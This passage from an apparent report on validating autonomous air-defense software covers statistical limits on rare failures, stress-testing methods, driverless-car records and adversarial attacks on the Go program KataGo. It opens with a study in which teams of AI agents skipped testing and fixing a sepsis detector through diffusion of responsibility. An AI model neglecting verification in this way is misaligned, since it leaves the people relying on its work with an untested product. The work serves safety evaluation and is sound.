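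With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A tester who saw only the recommender results would have badly misjudged how a Mythos Preview team would handle the sepsis task.

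Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across the models, the single agent caught 24 points more of the cases than the team, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. The link was weaker in the recommender task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

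These agents were language models writing software under deliberately conflicting instructions, and all five models came from Anthropic's Claude family. The figures cannot be used to predict how often a group of air-defense batteries would fail, but they do show that good results from one unit may not carry over to a group of identical units, even when all of them are cooperating. Batteries could show a similar gap for a different reason. If the data link is slow, two batteries might each hold fire because the last message each received showed the other engaging the target.

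Adding identical batteries does not provide an independent check either. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If one battery misclassifies falling wreckage as a new attack, every battery that can detect the wreckage may fire at it until they all run out of interceptors.

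## What a long run without failures says about rare events

Testers who cannot cover 95 trillion combinations can still put an upper limit on the failure rate if the simulator draws scenarios at random, with the frequencies they will have in real use. The limit then depends on how many runs the battery has passed. The number of possible combinations drops out of the calculation, as population size does in a poll.

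### The rule of three

Suppose the battery misbehaves in a fraction *p* of engagements. It passes one random run with probability 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean runs, a tester can rule out, at the usual 95% level, any value of *p* that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the solution of

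(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the runs would have revealed a one-in-a-million behavior |
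|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

The last column is the detection probability from the earlier discussion of Bayes' theorem. If a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the battery has some one-in-a-million behavior, 10,000 clean runs should lower that estimate only to 19.8%.

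For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, so an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes 4.6 million clean runs. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same multipliers for industrial safety software. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the calculation to AI control policies learned from data, where about 45 clean episodes are enough for 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time.

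Ladkin explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. This interpretation works for someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, because Bayes' theorem then requires almost exactly the same number of failure-free runs. A reviewer with reason to distrust the test battery should be less than 95% confident.

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a limit of one in a million from three million to about 4.7 million, and that figure holds only if the developers don't change the software. If they fix the fault, the count starts again from zero.

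### A rare behavior in a large force

A one-in-a-million failure would hardly matter to a single battery that made a few decisions a year. But if an army has 1,000 batteries, and each decides 1,000 times a day whether an aircraft is a threat, together they make a million decisions a day. If the software wrongly fires once in a million decisions, the army should expect about one wrongful engagement a day, even though 10,000 simulated decisions had only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. To show that the whole force would average less than one a year, the testers would need about 1.1 billion clean trials.

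Testers must also count the same unit, whether engagements or decisions, in the test as in the field. If each simulated engagement contains 20 decisions, 10,000 engagements contain 200,000. But the decisions within one engagement share the same weather, jamming and radar condition, so testers cannot treat the 200,000 decisions as independent trials.

Civil aviation has long set its requirements with fleets in mind. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the common requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour, or one per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

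These figures are averages, and machines with the same design may all fail at once, as Sparrow and colleagues warned. A software fault is in every copy from the start, whereas mechanical parts wear out at different times in different machines. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur, so the uncertainty is about when they will recur.

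Suppose the trigger is an atmospheric condition that covers the whole front once in 1,000 days and makes every battery fire wrongly once. The long-run average is still one wrongful engagement a day. But the army would see 999 days with no wrongful engagements and then 1,000 in a single day, too quickly for anyone to learn from the first and switch off the other batteries. An enemy who discovered such a trigger and could reproduce it could cause these failures without waiting for the condition to occur naturally.

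### Showing very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing such requirements would take. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> in a 10-hour mission, or about 10<sup>10</sup> hours between failures on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the system is this reliable, testers would need to run the copies for about three times as long without a failure.

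Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking how long a system that has worked so far is likely to keep working. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. An observer with no prior knowledge might treat every rate as equally likely. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible, and each rate deserves a weight proportional to e<sup>−λ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours over those weights gives

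*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer must have already seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of seeing another billion. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must, in effect, believe before the test begins that the system will last a million hours.

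Testers who fix faults as they find them do improve the software, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give these figures from the testing of a command-and-control system, with both times in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
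| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same pattern consistently. It occurs because testers remove the most easily triggered faults first, and those that remain can cause failures very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give much confidence that it has not.

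Engineers have tried to avoid the enormous test times by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so when one program fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Testers would have to measure directly how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing any other system with such a low failure rate.

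### How far cheap simulation helps

Most of these totals assume testing in real time, a constraint that simulation can remove. At the earlier rate of a million simulated engagements a day, three million clean runs take three days. Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion engagements would take about eight years, or ten months with ten times as many simulators. That is expensive, but a major weapons program could afford it.

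Butler and Finelli themselves conceded this for slow systems. A system that makes few decisions per mission needs fewer tests, because each decision can be allowed a higher chance of failure. For their target of 10<sup>−9</sup> in 10 hours, with each test taking a tenth of a second, they calculated the following times to an expected first failure on one machine:

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
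|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| once a minute | 1,900 years |
| once an hour | 31.7 years |
| once a day | 1.32 years |
| once a month | 16 days |

A thousand machines in parallel would finish the once-an-hour case in 12 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real systems would benefit. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, slower systems usually need more computing time for each input, and deciding whether an answer is right can take longer than producing it.

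The air-defense battery is a fast system if one counts radar readings, but a slow one if one counts engagements, provided the software starts each engagement from the same state. Suppose the battery fights one engagement a day and each takes ten minutes to simulate. The 7,000 simulators from the earlier example would then reach the expected first failure in about 14 months, far less than a million years.

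In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their original paper and agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the pass/fail check can be trusted. Even with a perfect simulator and a perfect check, the calculation would still require the scenarios to come in the same proportions as in real use and the runs to be independent.

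### When the simulated mix is wrong

Suppose the battery fires on friendly aircraft whenever small drones approach from two directions through heavy jamming, and the scenario generator produces that situation once in ten million runs. The battery would have a 74% chance of getting through three million runs without a failure. If the enemy uses the tactic in one attack out of 100, the battery will fail in 1% of attacks, which is 10,000 times the limit in the test report. That limit is statistically correct for the generator's mix of scenarios, but the enemy's attacks follow a different mix.

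Testers can allow for a limited mismatch between the simulator and the field. If no situation is more than 100 times as common in the field as in the simulator, the failure rate in the field cannot be more than 100 times the simulated rate. Three million clean runs would then support a limit of one failure in 10,000. But testers need a reason to believe the factor of 100, and no such factor exists for a situation that the simulator never produces. Importance sampling, which runs more of the dangerous scenarios and corrects for this afterward, also requires knowing how common situations are in the field compared with the simulator.

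Even a small difference in inputs can make software's past record a poor guide to how it will behave in a new application. Ladkin describes software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. That combination might be absent from years of operating records but come up occasionally in a new application. The software would fail each time, even though the old and new inputs otherwise matched. In another case, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

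### When the runs are not independent

A campaign can also contain fewer independent trials than scenarios. Suppose testers build three million scenarios from 1,000 recorded weather patterns, with 3,000 arrangements of aircraft for each. If a behavior depends only on the weather, they have tried only 1,000 cases, so the upper limit on its probability is 3 in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

Software that retains information from earlier operation raises a similar difficulty. Some nuclear protection systems return to a known starting state each time they have acted, and Ladkin accepts that engineers can treat their activations as independent trials. He argues that for an operating system, everything from start-up to shutdown is a single trial. A battery that operates for weeks and keeps its tracks in memory is more like the operating system. Its testers might have to simulate whole weeks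 in each trial, and could then run far fewer trials.

Repeated attempts also make a run without failures weaker evidence. A version that fails once in a million engagements has a 5% chance of passing three million runs. If developers keep rewriting the software without improving it, and submit 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer who sees only the successful campaign will not know how likely it was that some version would pass by chance. Reusing the old scenarios weakens the evidence further, because the developers have already corrected the software on the ones it failed.

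### Limits on failures nobody has listed

Testers can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often a behavior happens without naming it in advance, as long as they would recognize it as a failure when they saw it. If three million random runs contain no failure of any kind, the limit of one in a million applies to the combined rate of all recognizable failures, including those nobody had thought of.

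Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, extend this idea to campaigns that do find failures. They ask how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. In 1953, I. J. Good studied the similar problem of estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a species not yet recorded. His estimate is the share of sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably others that haven't been seen yet.

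Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on that chance after every run. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop testing once it is low enough, and the stated confidence still holds. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a standard version of Good's estimate adjusted for repeated checking.

For a weapons tester, this is probably the closest that statistics comes to addressing unanticipated behavior. It still supports only a claim about the rate of such behavior, not its absence, and it would have missed the falling wreckage case because the pass/fail check recorded that case as a pass. The basic version also needs independent samples from the distribution of real use. Li and colleagues can correct for samples from a different distribution, but only if the testers know how it differs.

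*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on similar limits for AI agents, identifies the main risk as people treating such certificates as unconditional safety claims. The certificates depend on assumptions that the audits do not test.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Like any confidence level, the rule of three leaves out what engineers already believe about the battery. If they have carefully verified parts of its design, or built many similar systems that worked, they may reasonably want the estimate to reflect that. Bayes' theorem can combine those beliefs with the test results, but when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting beliefs, and few experts can say how likely they think each possible failure rate is.

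Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of an assessor's starting beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the battery meets its design goal. The method then uses the full set of starting beliefs that fits this statement and gives the least favorable answer.

Bishop and colleagues show how much a small doubt can matter before any testing. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 99% chance that the system fails about once in 100,000 demands and a 1% chance that it fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, almost all of it from the possibility that the system always fails.

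Testing quickly reduces that doubt. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure falls to about one in 73,000, whereas the tests alone would support a limit of only one in 330. Most of the improvement comes from the expert's prior belief, so the reviewer needs to know the reasons for it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the number of clean runs needed. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 95% confident that the battery fails less than once in a million engagements. If the reviewer is 90% confident before testing that it fails at most once in 100 million, about 755,000 clean runs are enough. If the reviewer is only 10% confident of this, it takes 5.2 million, more than the rule of three requires. If the reviewer can say nothing else about the failure rate in advance, no number of clean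 runs will justify a limit below one in 100 million.

The history of earlier projects may not justify 90% confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Few developers of autonomous weapons have ten similar systems with records long enough to show that each met such a low failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, which is a more promising source of confidence than the learned software.

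The method also works only for the claim it was set up to support. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out that the most cautious starting beliefs for one claim may not be cautious for another. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence can greatly change the result.

Failure records can also lack important detail. An operator might log that the battery misclassified an object without recording whether it failed to engage a missile or targeted an airliner. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from data this coarse, even when they try to use it conservatively.

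### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars, which have a very large real-world record, offer a comparison. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND estimated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. The figure follows from the rule of three, since American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million.

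Zhao and colleagues recalculated the figure with conservative Bayesian inference. It fell to 69 million miles for engineers who began 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people, and rose to 476 million for those who began 10% confident.

They also considered a company that moves its cars to a new city or releases new software after 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain that the change makes the cars no more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. A military that updates a weapon's software or sends it to a new theater has the same problem.

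Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,030. With that many crashes, analysts can estimate a rate directly instead of reasoning from a record with no crashes.

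The mileage is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock required, but it does not satisfy their test. They calculated their figure for deaths, assuming that none occurred and that the cars and roads did not change.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). An overall average would therefore be a poor guide for a company about to enter a city like San Francisco.

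On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second freeway pause of the year. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. The 271 million miles therefore contained less evidence about freeways than the total might suggest.

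These failures are consistent with the injury figures, because a car that enters a closed work zone and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash. A company could therefore have an excellent injury record and still have this problem. The incidents were not purely unanticipated, since everyone knows that freeways have road works, but they illustrate how failures can coincide. In one incident, three robotaxis entered the same active construction zone, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *California DMV Bans Waymo Robotaxis From Freeways After Construction Zone Incidents* (2026).

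Simulation had not prevented the problem either. By 2020, as Zhao and colleagues note, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, over 36 times the RAND figure. Those runs used much older software, so they did not directly test the cars that failed in 2026.

Waymo's cars meet road works in ordinary traffic, where people can see a mistake and a regulator can respond to it. An air-defense battery may go years without a real attack and then face hundreds in a week, under conditions the enemy has chosen. Until then, almost all the evidence of how it handles real threats will come from simulation.

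## Searching for failures instead of sampling at random

If the battery fires on friendly aircraft once in a million engagements, testers who draw scenarios at random will need to run about a million for each failure they find. They can find failures much faster by concentrating on the situations most likely to produce them. But they need some idea of which situations those are, and wherever that idea is wrong, they can be less likely to detect a failure than if they had sampled at random.

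### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur in real use and then give each of those results less weight. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real use, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the scenario generator draws it. After *N* runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*),

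where *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it passed. A scenario that the generator draws 5,000 times too often counts for one five-thousandth as much.

Suppose heavy jamming and a broken transponder coincide in one engagement out of 10,000, and the battery then fires on a friendly aircraft 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is one in a million. To estimate it to within about 10%, testers need around 100 failures, which would take 100 million random runs. If the generator instead produces the dangerous combination in half of all runs, 20,000 runs will include it about 10,000 times and yield about 100 failures. To correct for the oversampling, testers weight each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million.

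To use the method, testers need a simulator, a pass/fail check, the operational distribution and a choice of *q*. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* is above zero wherever a failure could happen in real use. That condition is easy to meet in theory, but the estimate from a single campaign can still be badly wrong.

For example, the battery might also have an unsuspected fault that makes it fire on an airliner in about one in a million ordinary engagements. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 1% chance of revealing the second fault, so 99 campaigns out of 100 will report about half the true rate. In the hundredth, one failure with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about one in 10,000. The estimates average out to the true rate over many campaigns, but the reviewer sees the result of only one.

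The margin of error of about 10% would not reveal this problem, because the testers calculate it from the failures they saw. By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate in ordinary engagements, which is 300 times the rate in the report.

### Subset simulation

Testers who don't know which conditions are dangerous can use earlier results to choose their next tests. In 2001, the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation, a way to estimate how likely a structure is to fail under rare loads such as earthquakes. It treats a very rare event as the last in a chain of events that are each fairly common, given the one before.

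The method needs a score for how close each run came to failure. For the battery, this could be the smallest distance between an interceptor and a friendly aircraft. The testers begin with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the smallest distances. They make small random changes to those scenarios and run the new versions. They reject any change that pushes the distance above the largest among those 100, and accept the others at rates that keep the relative frequencies of scenarios the same as in real use. Once they have 1,000 runs again, they keep the closest 100 and repeat.

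Each stage reaches events ten times rarer than the last. If 100 of the 1,000 runs in the sixth stage end with a hit on a friendly aircraft, the estimated failure rate is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. The six stages take 5,500 runs in total, because each stage after the first reuses 100 runs from the one before. The later runs are variations on one another, so the estimate is less precise than it would be if they were independent, and testers may need to repeat the procedure to see how much the answer varies.

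The search works only if the score gets worse as a failure approaches. In the earlier example, the software overwrites its first track when a 65th object appears. A run with 64 objects may score no worse than a run with ten, so the scores would give testers no reason to try 65.

The method can also miss a whole class of failures in the first stage, when testers drop 900 of the 1,000 runs. If the 100 runs closest to failure all involve heavy jamming, the later stages will consist of variations on jamming. The battery might also fail after ten decoys in a row, but testers will already have dropped the scenarios with three or four decoys because they looked harmless. Small changes to the jamming scenarios are unlikely to bring those back, so the final figure will probably cover only one of the two failures.

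### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can nearly always make a system fail if they can make its surroundings bad enough. For example, no car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

A learning program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. At each time step *t* it chooses a disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>*, to which the testers' model gives a probability *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) in the current state *s<sub>t</sub>*. It then receives a reward:

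- the logarithm of that probability at every step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a program that maximizes its total reward first learns to cause a failure and then searches for a more probable way to cause it. Suppose the battery fires on a helicopter after either a freak radar echo with a probability of one in a million or three moderately unlucky events with a probability of one in 20 each. The second path has a probability of one in 8,000, so it would earn a higher reward.

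The simulator can be a black box, as long as it can restart, advance one step from a given random seed (a number that fixes all the chance events in that step), and return the probability of the step, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The method produces a list of seeds that engineers can use to replay the failure exactly. It assumes that disturbances at different moments are independent and that the testers' probability model is right.

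Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched simulated encounters between two and three aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the developers. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side, looking for encounters in which only the new system failed. A weapons program could use the same comparison to look for failures that a software update has introduced.

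The learning program in that work was a form of tree search, which tries branching sequences of events and spends more time on promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the rewards, was more efficient than tree search and uncovered failures that were more likely to occur.

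Both versions look for the single best path. Lee and colleagues explain that once the program has found one failure, all further effort goes into making the path to failure more probable. The program therefore gets no extra reward for finding a less likely failure of a different kind, even one that would do far more damage. They also say that search methods like this generally cannot prove that there are no failures.

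In war, the most likely path to failure may also be the wrong one to search for, because the enemy's attacks may not match the probabilities the testers assumed. A model based on past attacks would rate a new tactic as very unlikely, so the search would rank it near the bottom until the enemy began using it regularly.

### A measured speed-up and machine-written scenarios

The best-known measurement of how much testing time directed search can save comes from automated driving. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to make dangerous moves around the car under test when those moves mattered most. Because most driving is uneventful, they trained only on the critical moments. They then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, as in importance sampling. A real automated car drove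 on highway and urban test tracks while its software received the simulated traffic as if it were there. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

That saving would cut a million-run campaign to between 10 and 1,000 runs. But the researchers were looking for crashes, which are easy to define, and they could calculate the weights from records of how people drive. Weapons testers have no comparable record of how a future enemy will attack. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, raises the same problem for civilian engineering methods in general. It says the main question is what engineers must add to make these methods trustworthy in "contested, adversarial, and denied conditions", and recommends a baseline of adversarial testing by 2027.

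*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a system that uses language models to write test scenarios for drones. A developer enters an aim, such as testing whether a drone can track a missing person. One language model searches a collection of 205 past drone incidents, taken from British accident reports, a NASA reporting system and Wikipedia, and drafts an environment, a mission and the properties to check. After a person reviews the draft, other models turn it into files that the simulator and the drone's software can run, and another model helps analyze the flight logs.

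The incident records widen the search beyond what the developers would have thought of. Duvvuru and colleagues mention a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter, started tracking a dog that crossed their path, and crashed into a tree. But the records contain only things that have already gone wrong, mostly with other machines. AutoSimTest also checks the generated files against rules to catch the language models' mistakes. The sample rules allow winds of up to 50 miles per hour and altitudes of up to 400 feet. Those limits are sensible for a small drone, but unless someone changes them, no scenario will test it in a 60-mile-per-hour gust.

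Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, propose a system that would explain a drone's failure and write follow-up scenarios based on it. If the drone lost its target near dense trees during gusts and poor satellite reception, the new scenarios would use stronger gusts, different target paths or an earlier loss of signal. The design is at an early stage, and they have published no measurements of how many failures it finds. Follow-up scenarios would help engineers understand a failure they have already seen, but would use simulation runs that could have searched for failures under other conditions.

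### How Go programs lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of how much a search can miss. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The program plays the real game, so testers don't have to worry about whether a simulator is realistic, and the rules determine who has won. If testers miss a serious weakness for years, the cause is not a poor simulator or a faulty pass/fail check.

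*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of work by a single high-end graphics processor. Self-play already searches for weaknesses, since each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. The researchers trained an opponent that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query what KataGo would do in any position but had no access to its internal weights.

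The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The patched version was about as strong as the original, and a tester might reasonably have considered the problem solved.

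When the researchers repeated the training, they found a different weakness. The new opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without look-ahead. This weakness had also been there during the first search, but the training did not push the opponent to find it because the passing trick was already winning nearly every game.

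Ordinary measures of strength did not reveal either problem. The opponents play badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet they beat a program that beats professionals. Human experts learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs that the opponent had not trained against.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had adopted, started a small share of the self-play games from ring positions. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They tried this because some people suspected that KataGo's more local processing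 caused the flaw. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work. Look-ahead is the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. About 64 is enough for KataGo to play better than any person.

| Defending program | Attack | Look-ahead | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 version, patched against the passing trick | original ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
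| 2022 version, unpatched | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 version, trained on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| same | same | 65,536 | 27% |
| same | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 version, trained on more positions | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| same | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
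| same | same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. The December 2023 version lost far fewer games when it looked further ahead, and the version after nine rounds nearly always beat the separately trained attacker once it examined 4,096 positions. Each defended KataGo also did well against the attacks it had trained on. But newly trained attackers beat every defense, often using only a small fraction of the defender's computing time. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people find these variations no harder to handle than the original. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then cannot legally recapture.

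A defense can therefore look much better against old attacks than against new ones. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two types of network and cut the original attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games the original attacker had played. They did not train a new attacker against their program, so the result is good evidence about those games but much weaker evidence about what a determined opponent could find.

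In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he has added so many examples to its training. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the space inside them and in how many other groups are fighting around them, and he expects some combination of these to keep defeating the program. Combinations multiply in the same way for the battery, which makes it impossible to test exhaustively.

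Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* (2026) that the familiar ring attack no longer works, but he believes many other weaknesses exist. He pointed out that the ring became famous because it was easy to understand, and that others may be much harder to recognize. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but the history of the game supports it.

An enemy might not have a copy of the battery's software to practice against, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. That would make an attack harder, but a captured battery would provide a copy, and the ring strategy also worked on programs that the attacker had never seen. The army should train several attackers of its own before the enemy does, from different starting points, and repeat the process after every fix. If the latest attacker finds no failures, that is stronger evidence of safety than a set of random runs without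 failures, but KataGo also looked safe after each patch until somebody trained another opponent.

### Good–Turing estimation and when to stop

Agrawal and colleagues list when to stop searching as an open problem for their system. I. J. Good's species estimate, which Li and colleagues extended, offers a partial answer, at least for random runs. It is known as Good–Turing estimation because Good developed an idea of Alan Turing's. For the battery, the species are types of behavior, and testers divide the number of types seen in exactly one run by the total number of runs.

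If 12 types appeared exactly once in 100,000 runs, the estimate is 12/100,000, or 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. If testers set aside any one run and compared it with the other 99,999, its type would be new only if it appeared in none of them. That is true of 12 of the 100,000 runs, so the testers use that fraction to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type.

In symbols, let type *i* appear in a run with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The chance that run *N* + 1 shows a new type is on average

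Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

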